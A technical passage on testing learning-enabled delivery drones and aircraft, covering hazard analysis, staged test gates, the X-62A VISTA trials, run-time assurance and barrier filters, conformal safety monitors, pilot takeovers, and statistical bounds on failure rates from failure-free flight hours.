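Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, use a method that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst draws who or what controls each part of the operation, then asks how each command could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe when the controller gives it, when the controller fails to give it, when it comes at the wrong time, or when it lasts too long or too short. Applied to the delivery aircraft's "descend" command, this produces four test points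 straight away:

- The aircraft descends onto a wire.
- It stays level although a helicopter is approaching.
- It starts to descend too late.
- It stops descending before it is clear of the helicopter's path.

No component has to break in any of these cases.

Covering the operating domain is a separate aim. Suppose the team distinguishes five wind speeds, four kinds of light, four kinds of obstacle and three parcel weights. That makes 240 combinations, which may be too many to fly. However, 20 well-chosen flights can include every pair of conditions at least once. Those flights would reveal a fault that occurs whenever low sun and a thin wire are combined, but they could miss one that occurs only when the parcel is also heavy, so the team should run all 240 combinations in the simulator.

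Introducing faults deliberately tests the response to problems that might not occur naturally during a short trial. Lee's plan includes stalling the network's computation and interrupting a communication link. For the wind compensation, the most informative fault may be slightly wrong readings from a motion sensor for ten minutes. The aircraft might fly acceptably during that time while the update rule uses those readings to adjust the compensation incorrectly, so the tester has to check the next flight as well.

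All these methods direct the team towards trouble, which makes them good at finding faults and poor at measuring how often faults occur. To estimate a rate, the team has to draw flights at random from expected operations, with the mix of addresses, hours and weather that customers will produce. If $\lambda_c$ is now the chance of failure per delivery in condition $c$, $w_c$ the share of real deliveries flown in that condition and $q_c$ its share of the test flights, then

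$$\text{test result} \approx \sum_c q_c\,\lambda_c \qquad\text{but}\qquad \text{rate in service} = \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_c$$

Suppose the team flies 100 deliveries past thin wires at dusk and loses control in 8, then flies 100 ordinary deliveries and loses control in none. The raw failure rate is 8 in 200, or 4%. If only one real delivery in 1,000 involves thin wires at dusk, those conditions add 8 failures per 100,000 deliveries. Ordinary deliveries could add far more, because an aircraft that fails on one in 100 of them would still have better than one chance in three of completing 100 without a failure. It would fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 deliveries.

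Reweighting the results by $w_c$ helps only if the team knows those shares and has sampled fairly within each condition. Testers looking for faults rarely sample fairly, because they pick the thinnest wire and the worst light. Rare-event simulation can correct for deliberate oversampling, but only where the team knows the sampling probabilities. Conditions that nobody thought of have no test flights to reweight. It is sensible to keep two sets of flights, one for finding faults and one for counting failures, and to assign each flight to a set before take-off.

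### The X-62A trials

The most developed example of this build-up in the air comes from the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified to imitate other aircraft and hand its controls to experimental software. Since 2022 several teams have used it to fly machine-learning pilots, usually called agents. As far as the published accounts show, the agents learned on the ground between flights, so the flights tested a quick succession of trained versions rather than a system that learned in the air.

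Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed the hazards of a hypothetical test on the X-62A or a similarly equipped Learjet, in which a neural network would join formation with a piloted aircraft. Their analysis, which was not the safety case for the later dogfights, describes the protections in detail. A safety pilot on board can take control at any time. The test system restricts the experiment to a small part of what the aircraft can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover, and automatic "safety trips" switch off the experimental software at set limits. The lead aircraft can be simulated by a computer at first, then flown by a person in a ground simulator, and finally replaced by a real aircraft.

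The first agents made 12 flights against simulated opponents between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The test team varied the starting conditions between test points. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, or update an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency behind the dogfighting programme, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

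Flights against a real F-16 followed in 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes how the tests progressed from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. That is a good result for a demonstration, but 21 test flights are far too few to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

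*Autonomy for the World*, published by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says that before live flight an agent was expected to win more than 90% of its offensive matches and lose fewer than 10% of its defensive ones. The engagement had to stop if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another. Pilots on the early flights still found the agent too aggressive as it closed in to shoot. They suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the other aircraft, and the engineers built that limit into the training. A win rate doesn't measure how alarming an approach is to the other pilot, so an agent could meet the win and loss thresholds and still fly badly. This is a company's account of its own success, but its admission that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one" makes it more believable.

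Across those 21 test flights the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. A civil certification programme would normally stop and reassess after changes on that scale. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited the safety trip system for the pace. The trips and the safety pilot's switch did not depend on the agent, so the team could replace the agent without proving each version safe by itself. The delivery company could copy this arrangement on its closed range, provided its protections are equally independent and stay the same while the learned software changes.

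Later tests have made the task more realistic. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its agent had flown more than 100 test points in a missile-evasion exercise called Have Remy. The Aviationist noted that it was unclear whether the team repeated the cycle of development, training and flight or completed it only once. Students at the school also gave feedback on algorithms that compare the agent's behaviour in flight and in simulation, which is the comparison a civil gate needs.

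In April 2026 the school ran HAVE HEAT, in which an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Before that, the agent didn't have to find its opponent, because the test system gave it the opponent's position and motion directly (Search, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reported 27 intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing. The count alone doesn't give a success rate. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter rules for keeping it within set limits (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers earlier flights that tested run-time assurance on the X-62A and completed all 14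 test points with a human pilot in the loop.

### What a military range leaves untested

A test range removes most of what makes civil flight difficult. The T-38 and F-16 pilots knew about the test and had agreed on limits with the team, unlike a helicopter pilot over the delivery route. HAVE HEAT tested whether an agent can act on real sensor data about an expected aircraft. A detect-and-avoid system must also notice unexpected aircraft, without swerving for birds and cranes.

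Dogfights above 10,000 feet also leave time for a recovery, whereas the delivery aircraft would fall from sixty metres to the ground in about three and a half seconds. It has no room for a pilot on board, and a remote pilot would notice a problem later and depend on a radio link that may be part of the problem. The hazard analysis for the X-62A covered only the time on the range, between a human pilot flying the aircraft in and flying it out. It therefore excluded take-off, landing and the trip through shared airspace, where a delivery service has most of its contact with the public.

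Civil tests can use the same build-up, independent limits, virtual opponents and early feedback from pilots. But the X-62A's safety record does not carry over to them, because it comes from one unusual aircraft flown with a trained pilot aboard and no homes below.

### Gates that stopped a trial

Lee's drone has not yet left the simulator because it must first meet conditions written in advance. The first version of the paper, published on 26 October 2026, set out the tests before any had run. The second, dated 3 November, reported the first results and listed the remaining tests. The plan calls for tethered flight and then free flight in a netted arena, at speed limits of 1, 3 and 5 metres per second. Foam obstacles come next, followed by sparse forest and then dense forest, with a safety pilot holding a radio override throughout.

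The drone must meet two requirements before it moves from the simulator to the net. First, the delay from camera to flight controller on its intended onboard computer must be at most 50 milliseconds in 99% of cases. Second, it must meet safety targets in unfamiliar conditions. The software produces an uncertainty signal that should rise before a collision. When a randomly chosen moment just before a collision or near miss is compared with a randomly chosen ordinary moment, the signal must be higher at the dangerous moment at least 75% of the time. The safety layer must also reduce the crash rate without lengthening missions by more than 15%.

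Lee reports that neither condition is met, because neither has been tested. Lee measured timing on a data-centre processor, and the simulated forests had no wind or moving obstacles. This missing evidence is reason enough not to move to the next stage, and the crash rates were also too high. Lee had added a shield, a set of fixed rules that keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds and overrides dangerous commands. Across six trained versions, with 180 missions each, the shield cut the share of missions that ended in a collision with a tree or the ground from 72.2–82.2% to 22.2–42.8%.

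However, the safety gate requires only that crashes become less frequent. A fall in the crash rate from 72% to 22% would meet that requirement if it also held in unfamiliar conditions, so the drone could move to physical flight while still crashing regularly. A net and a tether may make that tolerable, but using the same requirement before a flight over farmland would be reckless. Every gate after the netted flights therefore needs a maximum crash rate as well as an improvement.

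### Moved gates and inherited passes

Staging can fail even when every stage appears complete, for example if the team changes the pass criterion or the system after seeing the result. The paper on the 2023 forest flights reports that 80% of its 25 flights were successful, including 7 in which the drone hit a tree and carried on. Only 52% avoided hitting a tree. If the next stage required a 75% success rate, the drone would pass under the first definition and fail under the second, so a team that chose the definition after the flights could decide whether the drone passed.

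Repeated attempts can also let an unsafe aircraft pass a gate, and the problem is harder to notice. Suppose a gate requires 20 flights without a crash, and the aircraft crashes on average once in ten flights. It has a 12% chance of passing. If the team makes a small change that has no effect after each failure and tries up to five times in total, the chance of passing rises to nearly 48%. If the team then reported only the passing attempt, the aircraft would look safe.

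The first version of the shield flew 36 of the 180 test missions, and Lee openly reports revising it in light of the crashes, so the design wasn't fully independent of the test. On the 144 missions not used in the revision, the best version succeeded 52.1% of the time, compared with 52.2% overall, so the revision doesn't seem to have inflated the score. But those missions took place in the same simulated forests, and Lee never used the set of new forests reserved for development. The paper lists eight departures from the original plan, including flying 180 missions per version instead of the planned 500 per condition. For a trial near people, someone outside the development team should hold back a set of test conditions until the design is final, and the record should include every failed attempt.

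The other way is to approve a new version because its predecessor passed. Lee's second version trained on the first version's data and more, but without the shield it succeeded on only 12.8% of missions, compared with 21.1% for the first. With the shield, the second version crashed on 38.3% of missions and the first on 22.2%. If the gate had allowed crashes on up to 30% of missions, the first version would have passed and the second would have failed. Lee found no statistically significant difference in success between the two with the shield, so the second may not be worse on that measure, but a team could not have assumed it was as good.

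For the delivery aircraft, a practical rule is that any change sends it back to the earliest test stage whose result the change could alter. Version 5 of the obstacle detector returns to simulation and the hardware bench, then to the range for the tests with wires and branches, before it flies over anyone. The team calculates separately how much of version 4's flight record still counts. The wind compensation cannot go back to simulation after every landing, so the tests it passes must cover the update rule and a stated range of parameter values. If a value drifts outside the range that the earlier stages explored, the aircraft has in effect moved past a test stage without anyone's approval, and it should land and return to a state that the team has tested.

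## Safety pilots, automatic backups and what they do to the evidence

The delivery aircraft will start its outdoor flights with some faults that earlier stages missed, so the team needs ways to keep those faults from hurting anyone. These protections also change what the team can learn from the flights. If a safety pilot takes control when the aircraft seems two seconds from crashing, the log records a safe landing, and nobody knows for certain whether the software would have recovered by itself.

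A trial normally combines several layers of protection:

| Layer | What it does in the delivery trial | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety pilot | Watches the aircraft directly on the range and takes manual control | A slow reaction, or too much trust in the aircraft |
| Remote pilot | Supervises BVLOS flights by radio and can order a return or a landing | Delay on the radio link, or missing information |
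| Run-time assurance | Overrides the learned software automatically at set limits | A false sensor reading, or a hazard it doesn't check for |
| Geographic limit | Turns the aircraft back before it leaves its volume | A position error, or a strong gust near the edge |
| Lost-link procedure | Flies the aircraft home or lands it when the radio signal stops | An obstacle or another aircraft on the programmed route |
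| Flight termination | Stops the motors and opens the parachute | People underneath, or a fault that also disables the termination system |

The last layer of protection, the kill switch, has failed in practice. On 4 July 2019, during a demonstration at Goodwood in southern England, a remote pilot lost control of a 95-kilogram uncrewed aircraft and operated its kill switch, which had no effect. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, the aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet and entered controlled airspace at a holding point for flights arriving at Gatwick Airport. It crashed when its battery ran out, about 40 metres from occupied houses and 700 metres outside its operating area.

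Layers can also fail together because they share a sensor. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other while the company was testing new software in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says that false readings from lidar (a laser distance sensor) made the software treat the drones as already landed. The software then cut power to the propellers at heights of 217 and 183 feet, close to the drones' cruising height for deliveries. The previous model had a backup sensor that this one lacked. Bloomberg attributed the false readings to rain, but according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the American accident investigators' final report found no rain in the area that day.

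Amazon says it tests its backup flight computer by deliberately disabling the primary one. This shows that the switch to the backup works, but a backup that reads the same faulty sensor could make the same mistake. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites nuclear plants as a similar case. The main concern there is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is a backup with a different design.

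### One cycle of run-time assurance

Run-time assurance uses a simpler system to supervise flight software that nobody can fully verify. *GURU* traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. In aviation, the main reference is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM lists this edition, F3269-21, as active. It covers any "complex function" that has not gone through normal aviation design assurance, and one appendix deals with a neural network that adapts in flight.

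Suppose the delivery aircraft is flying at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted volume, because the wind compensation has adapted badly. Several times a second, the run-time assurance system goes through these steps:

1. **Check the inputs.** The system discards impossible readings and compares independent sensors, so that the later steps don't rely on a single faulty one.
2. **Predict.** The monitor calculates where the aircraft would stop if the backup controller took over now. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes 22.5 metres, and a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 4.5 metres.
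3. **Compare with a limit.** The team adds 8 metres for gusts and sets the trigger threshold 35 metres from the edge.
4. **Switch or blend.** At the threshold, the backup controller takes over the motors completely, or the system mixes its commands with those of the learned software.
5. **Recover.** The aircraft stops and moves back inside. The monitor may then return control to the learned software.

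*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that correcting a single command is enough if that command breaks a limit, but that the backup should take over completely once the assumptions behind the learned software no longer hold.

In ASTM's terms, the edge of the volume is a predefined bound. If the aircraft crosses the trigger threshold but stays within the bound, the backup takes over and the run-time assurance has worked, even if the backup has to fly the rest of the way home. If the aircraft crosses the bound, the run-time assurance has failed. ASTM also wants designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth, so the monitor might wait until the aircraft is 20 metres inside the threshold before it returns control.

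The protection covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and the backup can deal with it. If the monitor works in winds up to 15 metres per second but the backup can brake reliably only up to 12, the coverage ends at 12. ASTM requires designers to work out this coverage and use the system only within it. Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the completed recovery.

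### The barrier filter on the X-62A

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports the most demanding published flight test of blending. The X-62A flew five times between 9 and 20 September 2024 with a filter called Guardrails between the pilot's stick and the flight controls. The test pilots tried to exceed altitude and g-force limits and to cross a virtual boundary (a geofence). In one test, the pilot kept trying to roll towards the geofence for about 25 seconds while the filter held the aircraft parallel to it.

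The filter uses a control barrier function, a number that stays at or above zero while the aircraft is safe. Let $h(x)$ be the distance to the nearest limit when the aircraft is in state $x$, which includes its position, attitude and rates of motion. Keeping $h$ positive is not enough, because an aircraft one metre from the boundary at full speed is still inside but cannot stop. The filter therefore predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began immediately. Let $x_t$ be the predicted state $t$ seconds into that manoeuvre, which lasts $T_b$ seconds. The safety margin is

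$$m(x) = \min\left\{\min_{0\le t\le T_b} h(x_t),\; h_b(x_{T_b})\right\}$$

where $h_b$ is at or above zero if the aircraft ends in a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely. The condition that the filter enforces is $m(x)\ge 0$ at all times, which means that a safe way out always remains. On the X-62A, the way out was a level 180-degree turn. For the delivery aircraft, it could be braking to a hover.

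The filter then mixes the pilot's command $u_p$ with the backup's command $u_b$:

$$u = (1-a)\,u_p + a\,u_b, \qquad a = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,m)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how early the filter intervenes. With $\beta = 1$, the backup has 5% of the control at a margin of 3, half at 0.7 and all of it at zero. At zero margin, the aircraft is flying the manoeuvre that the filter has already predicted to be safe, so the margin cannot become negative if the prediction is right.

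That proof depends on the model of the aircraft. The filter's model treated the X-62A as a point mass, left out wind and had the nose always pointing exactly along the flight path. In the model, roll rate and g-force responded to commands with a simple delay. The real response was more complicated, so the measured g-force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The paper still counts all 14 test points as successes. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft also bounced gently up and down as control passed between the pilot and the filter. Some tests involved rapid losses of speed, which the filter neither modelled nor limited.

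These are strong results against deliberate attack, but 14 test points are too few to measure a rare failure rate. The mathematics would be the same if a learning system gave the commands instead of a pilot. The paper also describes a test with a small aircraft, which is closer to the delivery case, in which a quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour stopped short of a geofence.

Ignoring wind would be a serious gap for the delivery aircraft, because the aircraft's fault is likely to appear in a gust. The backup must also hold the aircraft's position without the learned wind compensation, or the predicted escape route could change after every flight.

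### A monitor with a statistical guarantee

Some dangers have no simple formula for $h$, or the aircraft's behaviour may be too uncertain to predict exactly. Instead, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, used simulated failures to learn when to warn the pilot. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other, and gave each simulated aircraft slightly different aerodynamic properties. A run counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached half a g.

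The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and scores how much more that state resembles past unsafe runs than safe ones. Conformal prediction then sets the alarm threshold using the ranks of past examples. If 50 past unsafe runs and a new one come from the same source, the new run is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks. Setting the threshold so that 46 of the 50 past runs would trigger the alarm therefore limits the chance of missing the new one to 5 in 51, or about 10%. With 50 examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is about 2%, unless the alarm sounds all the time.

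In 500 simulated runs, the miss rate stayed below the promised limit. A simpler alarm based on predicted sideways acceleration gave fewer false alarms, but designers can use it only when they know which quantity to limit.

The guarantee limits the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor fails to warn at least a quarter of a second ahead. It doesn't limit how many runs become unsafe. If one run in 100 becomes unsafe and the monitor misses 10% of those, one run in 1,000 becomes unsafe without a timely warning. If the aircraft changes so that ten runs in 100 become unsafe, that figure rises to one in 100, even if the miss rate stays the same.

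The miss rate may change, because the guarantee holds on average over aircraft drawn from the simulated range and flying the same manoeuvre. A learning system can move outside that range. A quarter of a second also gives a pilot very little time to notice an alarm and abort, so the method looks more useful for triggering an automatic backup.

### What 1,000 hours without a crash measure

Suppose the delivery aircraft flies 1,000 trial hours without a crash, but the safety pilot takes over four times and the automatic backup eight times. The crash-free record is a result for the learning system, the backup and an alert pilot together. To estimate how the learning system would do alone, the team has to decide what would have happened without each takeover. The most cautious choice is to count all 12 as failures.

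The table gives the upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate.

| What the figure describes | Failures counted | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with safety pilot and automatic backup | 0 | 0.003 |
| Aircraft with automatic backup only | 4 | 0.009 |
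| Learning system alone | 12 | 0.019 |

The same flights therefore give bounds that differ by a factor of six. None of these bounds is low enough to support the example claim of less than 0.001 per hour.

Which row applies depends on what the company will operate. If every delivery aircraft keeps the automatic backup, its eight successful takeovers count in the aircraft's favour. The team can't use the first row as evidence for the delivery service, because the service won't have a safety pilot. The middle row may be too pessimistic, because the backup might have acted a moment later if the pilot had waited.

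Takeovers also affect what a learning system learns. If the wind compensation stops updating whenever the backup flies, it never learns from the worst part of a gust. If it keeps updating, it may learn from motion that the backup's commands caused. The team should record which of these happens, because there will be no safety pilot in service, and that will also change the data the system learns from.

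### Replaying a takeover

A simulator can help narrow the gap between 0.003 and 0.019. The team restores the aircraft's position, speed, wind and learned state from just before the takeover, disables the backup and lets the simulated flight continue. It repeats this many times with slightly different gusts. Suppose the aircraft flies on safely after nine of the takeover points but crashes in nearly every repetition after the other three. Counting those three as failures gives a bound of about 0.008 per hour for the learning system alone.

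That figure treats the simulator's results as certain. If the simulator were wrong about two of the nine harmless cases, the bound would rise to about 0.011. It is most likely to be wrong in these cases, because pilots tend to intervene when an aircraft does something the team didn't expect. The flight recording also contains no camera images or gust data from the path the aircraft would have flown without the takeover. If a helicopter pilot turned away after seeing the takeover, the team has to guess what that pilot would otherwise have done. A cautious team would count a takeover as a failure unless the replay stays harmless under every plausible setting, and would choose this rule before the trial.

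Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested a safety monitor on a simulated car. They first recorded the car driving without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. They then repeated each drive exactly, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the original hazard. This method isolates the monitor's benefit but leaves out accidents that the monitor causes. For the delivery aircraft, one such accident would be a needless rapid descent onto a wire.

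Testers can also use replays to calculate the three measures proposed in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*: how much safety the monitor adds, how much danger remains, and how much the monitor reduces performance. The third measure matters because a backup that ends one delivery in five might keep the crash rate low, but few customers would want the service.

### How trust changes the takeover count

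Takeover counts also depend on the pilot. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of trials in Canada with a two-seat aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. Two test pilots and three engineers studied the cockpit videos and flight data, then rated how much they had trusted the aircraft at each moment.

During take-off and landing, the pilot kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the automatic system. In cruise, the pilot moved the hand away and slowly came to trust the system as it kept flying more precisely than the pilot could. On the ground, pilots sometimes took over because they were impatient with how gently the aircraft taxied. Including those takeovers in a count of safety interventions would overstate the number of safety problems.

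This evidence is suggestive at best. The participants rated their trust from memory and recordings long after many of the flights, and five of the seven authors worked for the company developing the system. The study also didn't measure reaction times, which matter more for safety than reported trust.

ASTM allows a person to serve as the backup, but the trigger threshold must then account for that person's reaction time. In the earlier example, an automatic backup with a 0.3-second delay needed a threshold 35 metres from the edge. A remote pilot would need about 60 metres if they took two seconds to notice, decide and act, and about 90 metres if they took four.

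A safety pilot's growing trust can make the software appear to improve. Suppose the aircraft gets into 20 doubtful situations in every 1,000 hours. A nervous pilot intervenes in 12 of them, but after a year of good flights the same pilot intervenes in only four. Takeovers have fallen by two-thirds with no change in the software. If there is still no crash, the other 16 situations are evidence that the aircraft can recover unaided. But the pilot has become a less reliable backup, so the clean record from the first year is weaker evidence of how well the pilot protects the aircraft in the second.

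An automatic monitor can reduce this problem by recording every time the aircraft crosses a fixed threshold, whether or not the pilot reacts. The team can also measure the pilot's reaction time on the range by introducing harmless faults at unexpected moments, both at the start of a shift and late in it.

### The same backup with a new version

A backup that worked well with one version may work less well with the next, even if nobody has changed the backup. Strigini (2021) gave the reason in general terms: the safety that a monitor adds depends on which dangerous situations the main system creates. Terrosi and colleagues then showed it happening in their simulated car. They tested five stages of a neural network's training with the same monitor, on 2,400 scenarios each. These are the results for two of the stages in heavy vehicle traffic:

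| | Earlier network | Later network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later network was safer than the earlier one without the monitor, but less safe with it. Extra training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent and left more that it couldn't. A tester who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as before would have underestimated the later car's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels. The experiment shows that a safety argument can't assume this effect is absent, but it doesn't show how common the effect is, and its cars crashed far more often than any real vehicle.

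The same thing could happen to the delivery aircraft. Let $r_g$ be how often the learned software creates a hazard of kind $g$, and $c_g$ the share of those hazards that the backup resolves. The failure rate with the backup is

$$\sum_g r_g\,(1-c_g)$$

Suppose the backup uses a simple rangefinder that detects every branch but no wires. In 10,000 hours with version 4 of the obstacle detector, the aircraft would fly towards nine branches and one wire, and would hit only the wire. With version 5, it would fly towards one branch and two wires, and would hit both wires. Version 5 would make 70% fewer mistakes but lead to twice as many collisions.

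ASTM presents run-time assurance as a way to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is reasonable if the monitor and backup can handle anything the new version might do within their coverage. The simulated car's monitor missed at least a quarter of the crashes in heavy traffic, and a rangefinder that can't detect wires has a similar gap. When protection is incomplete, each new version needs to be tested together with its backup. Terrosi and colleagues recommend assessing the whole arrangement after every change, though they admit this is much more work than assessing the parts separately.

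The wind compensation changes on every flight, so retesting the backup after every change would mean retesting it after every flight. It is more practical to record the cause of each takeover and track how the mix of causes changes. If takeovers become rarer but more of them happen near the limits of what the backup can handle, the team should stop the adaptation and test the backup again.

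## What failure-free flight hours show about rare failures

A short trial can easily miss a rare failure. But the longer the delivery aircraft flies without losing control, the less likely it is to have a high failure rate.

To find the highest rate that remains believable, assume that the failure rate $\lambda$ is constant. Divide each hour into $n$ short slices, so that the chance of a failure in any slice is about $\lambda/n$. The chance of getting through $T$ hours without a failure is then

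$$\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{n}\right)^{nT} \approx e^{-\lambda T}$$

The upper confidence bound at 95% is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

This gives the earlier bound of 0.003 crashes per hour after 1,000 crash-free hours. To support the example claim of less than 1 crash per 1,000 hours, the team needs 3,000 crash-free hours, the figure EASA also uses for SAIL III.

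| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Years for a fleet flying 100 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 0.08 (30 days) |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 820 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 82,000 |

The last two rows are EASA's collision limits for uncontrolled and controlled airspace. No delivery company can show from flight hours alone that it meets them.

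A 3,000-hour trial has a 95% chance of revealing a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 hours, but only a 3% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 100,000 hours. An aircraft that is safer than claimed can also fail during the trial. If the claimed rate is one failure in 1,000 hours and the true rate is one in 10,000, the aircraft still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 hours.

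The team can still support the claim after one failure, but it then needs about 4,740 hours in total instead of 3,000. It should decide before the trial whether to allow this extension. If the team plans for 3,000 hours and extends the trial only after seeing a failure, an aircraft with a true rate of 1 failure per 1,000 hours has nearly an 8% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

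In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined whether engineers could avoid this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They modeled software as receiving $K$ inputs an hour and giving a wrong answer to each with probability $p$. Over $t$ hours, the chance of at least one failure is about $1-e^{-Ktp}$, the same curve as before.

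In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. Testers would wait about 1.14 million years for that failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Even then, a single failure would be a poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

Developers usually fix the software after each failure, and reliability-growth models extrapolate from the improvement by fitting a curve to the failure rate after each fix. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the six recorded stages, and the fitted line implied that each fix divided the rate by about four. At ten inputs a second, the target was a failure probability of about $2.8\times10^{-15}$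 per input, which would take 23 fixes. But developers can't fix a fault until it causes a failure, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to do so. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Those figures generously assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data, and even then the model saves too little testing to matter. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) similarly conclude that extrapolating the fall in takeover counts for self-driving cars is useful for planning a trial, but not for deciding whether the car is safe.

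Faster testing helps only systems that rarely have to act. If software receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's billionth-level target takes 16 days. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so this does not shorten its tests. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the small failure probabilities of several separately written programs. That calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, and testers would need just as much evidence to establish independence.

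Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems* (1993), reached the same conclusion about the amount of testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, draw on that work for a further point: confidence about a future much longer than the test must come mostly from what people believed before it. A short calculation illustrates this. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, then after $T$ failure-free hours the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

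$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For 95% confidence, the team can look only about 53 hours ahead.

These results don't rule out the delivery aircraft's claim of 1 in 1,000 hours. Butler and Finelli reserved "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 1 in 10 million hours, and a 3,000-hour trial is feasible. Airliner software has to meet ultrareliable targets, but Bishop and colleagues note that civil aviation regulators don't ask for statistical proof that it does. They instead accept evidence that the developers followed a demanding process. That evidence is also weaker for machine learning, because many of the established checks don't work on neural networks.

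### What has to be true of the flight hours

The bound of $3/T$ depends on four assumptions: the aircraft stays the same, it flies in representative conditions, its hours are independent, and the team notices every failure.

A new version breaks the first assumption, and so does a learned state that changes the failure rate from flight to flight. Butler and Finelli say only that a changing failure probability makes the problem harder, because testers would need a separate estimate for each point in time. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate as a first approximation if preventing accidents depends mainly on simple, unchanging safety functions. The simulated car described earlier shows how that approximation can fail after further training.

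Wear changes an aircraft's failure rate over time, even if the software never changes. Three hundred new aircraft flying ten hours each would complete 3,000 hours without showing whether a motor bearing survives to its 500th hour. The team should therefore report the longest time flown by any one aircraft as well as the fleet's total.

Unrepresentative weather has an effect that the team can calculate. As before, let $w_c$ be the share of service hours in condition $c$ and $q_c$ its share of trial hours. With no failures anywhere, the bound on the failure rate in service is

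$$\frac{3}{T}\times\max_c\frac{w_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose gusty air makes up 20% of service but only 5% of a 3,000-hour trial. The largest ratio of service share to trial share is then 4, so the bound rises from 1 failure in 1,000 hours to 1 in 250. If the trial includes no gusty air at all, the flight hours give no bound, because the aircraft might fail in every gust. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in self-driving vehicles, estimates a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one overall. This shows which of the listed situations have little evidence, but the team still has to list the situations that matter.

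Hours flown on the same day are rarely independent. Suppose radio interference occurs on one day in 50 and causes, on average, five losses of control on a day when the fleet flies 100 hours. Over a year, that averages one loss of control per 1,000 hours. A fleet that flies 3,000 hours in 30 days has about a 55% chance of seeing no failure, because it may never encounter the interference. If failures were independent, the chance would be 5%. The fleet would be much more likely to see a failure if it spread the same hours over a year.

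Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how doubt about independence affects confidence in the software. In their example, a growing failure-free record first raised confidence and eventually lowered it. A very long run of successes may come from good software, but it may also come from easy conditions that happened to last.

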